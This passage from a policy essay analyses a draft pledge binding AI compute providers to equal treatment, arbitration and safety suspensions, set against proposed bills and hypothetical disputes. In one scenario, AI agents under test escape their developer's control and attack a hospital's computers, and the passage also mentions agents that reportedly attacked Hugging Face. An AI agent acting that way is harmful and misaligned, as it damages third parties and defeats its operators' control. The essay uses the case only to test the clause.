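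The equal-treatment clause draws more on the law of railways and telephones. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposed regulating cloud computing like a public utility. Their preferred rule would bar cloud companies from owning AI models. Their fallback would require cloud companies to accept all customers at uniform public prices and to treat their own businesses like any other customer. Regulators once enforced such rules by making railways file their prices. While chips are scarce, Narechania and Sitaraman would consider the same duty for chip designers and manufacturers, which would cover Nvidia.

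They admit that equal treatment is harder to police than separation, for much the same reasons that Live Nation's promises were hard to police. They would also keep the equal-treatment rule after a separation, because an independent cloud company could still charge some customers a prohibitive price.

The most detailed proposal for compute is a sample bill in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) by Asad Ramzanali, a former White House technology official who gave the Senate testimony. The bill covers companies of any size that rent out computing infrastructure.

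| | Ramzanali's bill | The draft pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own laboratory | The provider must give it up within a year | Same queue above a published share |
| Discounts for large orders | Banned | Allowed if published |
| Shortages | No favours for the provider's own businesses or companies it has invested in | Equal cuts for everyone |
| Notice before a contract ends | No minimum | 180 days |
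| Remedy | Suits by officials, and by customers for triple damages | Arbitration, orders to supply and ordinary damages |

The ban on volume discounts seems too strict, because a provider that could not pass on the savings from a large order would overcharge its biggest customers or undercharge its smallest. The lack of a notice period is a more serious fault, since an independent provider could double every customer's prices at once without discriminating against anyone.

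Two proposals concern access to AI models instead of chips. *AI Neutrality* (2026) would forbid model providers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality, including in favour of their own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) would impose such duties only where evidence shows that a provider has become a gatekeeper, and would use service tests and logs to check compliance. A compute auditor could similarly submit the same job from the laboratory's account and from a customer's, then compare the waiting times.

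### A landlord doubles the rent

Suppose a provider called Northgate has 200,000 chips and its laboratory uses 80,000. A developer called Tarn rents 50,000, another called Quill rents 40,000, and smaller customers share the other 30,000. Everyone pays $3,000 per chip per month, so Tarn's rent is $150 million a month. Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX the same amount, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

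Northgate now asks Tarn for $300 million. Under a contract with 90 days' notice, Tarn would have to pay or leave within three months, but the draft allows it to take its complaint to the arbitration body.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Northgate gives notice and states its new price in writing |
| 30 | Talks fail, and Tarn asks for an arbitrator |
| 50 | Tarn's lawyers finish reading Northgate's comparable contracts |
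| 60 | Both sides make their final offers |
| 90 | The arbitrator picks one, and the new rent starts on day 181 |

Independent cloud companies rent out the same chips for $3,600 a month each, or $180 million a month for 50,000. Northgate knows that $300 million would lose, so it lowers its figure to $205 million. Tarn offers $170 million and wins, so it pays $2.04 billion for the renewal year instead of $3.6 billion. It also has almost 18 months from the first notice to find other servers.

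The draft helps Tarn much less if the whole market has tightened. If independents charge $5,800, a fair rent is $290 million and Northgate's original demand wins. Tarn has promised to accept the result for a year, so it owes $3.6 billion that it may not have. The one-year commitment is probably a mistake here, since a developer that refuses the rent loses the servers anyway. The clause could let Tarn leave on day 180 if it pays the costs of the arbitration.

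The market price could also be hard to find, because few independent companies rent out 50,000 chips in one place. The deed allows only one renewal, so after the extra year Northgate can take the chips back without naming any price.

### A shortage during a training run

A fire at an electricity substation takes 60,000 of Northgate's chips offline for six months. Northgate's laboratory is 90 days from finishing a new model. Cutting compute by 30% for both the laboratory and customers would extend that to about 129 days, so Northgate leaves the laboratory alone and cuts its customers' compute by half.

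| | Before the fire | Equal cuts | What Northgate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate's laboratory | 80,000 | 56,000 | 80,000 |
| Tarn | 50,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Quill | 40,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| Smaller customers | 30,000 | 21,000 | 15,000 |

Northgate must send out the figures by day 2, and Tarn complains to the arbitration body on day 3. Emergency arbitrators commonly have about two weeks to decide, so the order to share the chips equally arrives around day 20. If Northgate obeys, its model is ready about nine days earlier than it should have been. If it contests the order in court until day 90, the laboratory finishes on time and Tarn gets its chips back too late. The on-call reviewer in the safety clause should therefore handle shortages too, since 72 hours is enough to compare two columns of numbers.

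Northgate might also decide that breaking the promise is worth the cost. Customers would be short 24,000 chips, and 90 days' rent on those is $216 million. If each month's delay to the new model costs Northgate $1 billion, equal cuts would cost it about $1.3 billion. Customers could claim lost business as well as rent, but that is hard to prove. To remove the temptation, the deed would need a fixed payment of more than $54,000 for each missing chip, six times the rent. Under Cavendish v. Makdessi (2015), English courts enforce fixed payments that protect a legitimate interest, unless the payments are out of all proportion to it. A judge might accept six times the rent, though Northgate would contest it.

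Equal cuts also discourage providers from getting replacement chips. If Northgate leased 24,000 of them from another company, it would have to share them, and its own laboratory would get only 9,600. A better rule would let whoever pays for replacement chips keep them.

The draft's queue allocates new chips first come, first served. Ramzanali's testimony quotes the same rule from the 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company, under which "the first to come shall be first served", with an exception for government messages in emergencies. But a telegram occupied the line for minutes, while a training run can occupy chips for months, so a start-up may be next in the queue and still wait until its rivals' contracts end.

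### A safety suspension

Northgate detects an attack on a hospital's computers coming from 500 of Quill's 40,000 chips, where AI agents that Quill was testing have got out of control. Northgate disconnects all 40,000 chips. Quill complains to the on-call reviewer the same day, and Northgate has 24 hours to send its evidence.

By the third day the reviewer has ruled that the 500 chips stay off and the other 39,500 go back on. Quill has 14 days to find the fault and show that it has fixed it. During the rest of the 90 days, an ordinary arbitrator decides whether Northgate should have cut off the machines that took no part. If it should not have, Northgate owes about $12 million in rent for the three days, plus any lost business Quill can prove.

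The reviewer may need more than three days to make a sound decision, but even three days may be too long for Quill. The reviewer has to judge, perhaps from incomplete logs, whether the agents had spread beyond the 500 chips, and a mistake could restart an attack on a hospital. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were active for only about two and a half days, so an entire attack can be over before the reviewer rules. Meanwhile, Quill's users have no service. The reviewer could reduce both risks by restoring the 39,500 chips on the first day without a connection to the open internet, but that would help Quill's researchers more than its customers.

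The clause does not help Northgate if it suspects Quill of training a dangerous model. Northgate can tell the government, but the government may have no power to investigate. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill that would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models.

An organisation would also have to employ the reviewers. The law firm says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA also runs arbitration, so a similar body could keep technical reviewers on call. Developers would want to know how many of the new body's board members came from the cloud companies.

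### Why a provider would sign

Northgate could have collected an extra $1.8 billion in a year by doubling Tarn's rent. The draft takes most of that away, so Northgate needs something in return.

Northgate's best commercial reason to sign the deed is that customers may commit for longer, though during a shortage they will sign without it. Lenders charge less for a data centre whose tenants have signed for years. If the deed helped Northgate fill a $10 billion building with three-year tenants and cut its interest rate by one percentage point, it would save $100 million a year. That is much less than $1.8 billion, so this reason is enough only if Northgate expects few chances to raise a trapped customer's rent.

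A developer has more bargaining power before the provider builds. At that point Northgate needs signed tenants to raise the money, and the tenants can still go elsewhere, so they could make the deed a condition of signing. Standards bodies likewise ask for FRAND promises before they adopt a standard. Small cloud companies with no laboratory could sign the deed without giving up much and use it to win customers from Google or SpaceX.

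The largest buyers may not insist on a public deed, because a developer with Anthropic's budget can negotiate its own clauses and the deed would give its smaller competitors the same protection. Governments have a better reason to insist. Ramzanali testified that at least 37 American states give data centres tax breaks. In Missouri, a company can avoid state and local sales taxes on a data centre by investing $25 million and creating ten jobs. A state could also require the deed, so that a provider that refused to sign would pay the tax.

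Providers may also hope that a pledge will prevent stricter rules, and a recent promise about electricity shows how far that works. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising that households would not pay for the electricity supply of new data centres. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the pledge as the administration's alternative to new statutory duties. PBS's *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* lists the companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and quotes a critic who complained that the signatories were fighting state efforts to enforce the promise.

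Despite the pledge, the House of Representatives passed a Ratepayer Protection Act in September by 417 votes to 3, as Hale (2026) reported in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. But the bill posed little threat to the companies. It requires state regulators to consider a standard but not to adopt one, as the energy analyst Travis Fisher pointed out in the Cato Institute's *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement, Cato energy expert says*. Nobody can tell whether the pledge softened the bill, but a compute provider's lobbyists could reasonably hope for a similarly weak bill after a compute pledge.

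### The case for legislation

A provider that plans to squeeze its customers will not sign the deed, but a law would bind it anyway. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that competition cases come too late, because a market that has consolidated may not recover, and that American courts have made them hard to win. In Pacific Bell v. linkLine (2009), rival internet companies complained that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale access that they could not match its retail price. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all. An AI developer would have much the same case if Google charged it so much for chips that it could not match Gemini's prices without losing money. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn against waiting for the technology to settle, since by then the industry may be powerful enough to block any rule.

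Legislation could also fix faults in the draft that no provider can fix alone. Congress could set damages at three times the loss, which would avoid the dispute over penalties in the shortage case. It could make the duties survive a sale in bankruptcy, and it could authorise providers to agree on joint safety rules, which a private deed cannot protect from antitrust suits.

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, advised governments to hold back. They wrote for CERRE, a European research centre, on a project supported by Amazon, Microsoft and two telecoms regulators. They found that authorities were worried about how the market might develop, not about what companies had already done, and that new competitors were challenging the strongest suppliers. Google's sales of its chips to outside customers support the second finding. The first is weaker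 because Nvidia reportedly asked to approve its cloud partners' customers, though nobody has reported a compute provider doubling a developer's prices. Meyers and Bourreau also observed that AI developers tend to be sophisticated customers, which is true of Anthropic but less so of a start-up asking for its first 1,000 chips.

A badly designed law could reduce the supply of compute for rent. Ramzanali's bill exempts companies that use their own data centres and rent to nobody. SpaceX could comply by selling its Grok business, but it could also keep Grok and stop renting to outsiders, and Anthropic and Google would then lose the access that the bill is meant to protect. Equal-treatment rules without forced separation carry less of this risk, though strict ones might still lead a company to keep its chips for itself.

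A narrower law could require any company that rents out more than, say, 50,000 AI chips to publish terms on the ten subjects in the draft, and let customers sue if the company breaks its terms. Providers would still write their own terms, as developers write their own safety frameworks under California's SB 53, so some would promise very little. But a developer could compare the promises before signing, and a provider could not withdraw one by putting a whole-agreement clause in the contract. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* notes that state legislatures as well as Congress can pass neutrality rules for AI models. The same should be true for compute, so a state with many data centres, such as Virginia or Texas, would not have to wait for Congress.
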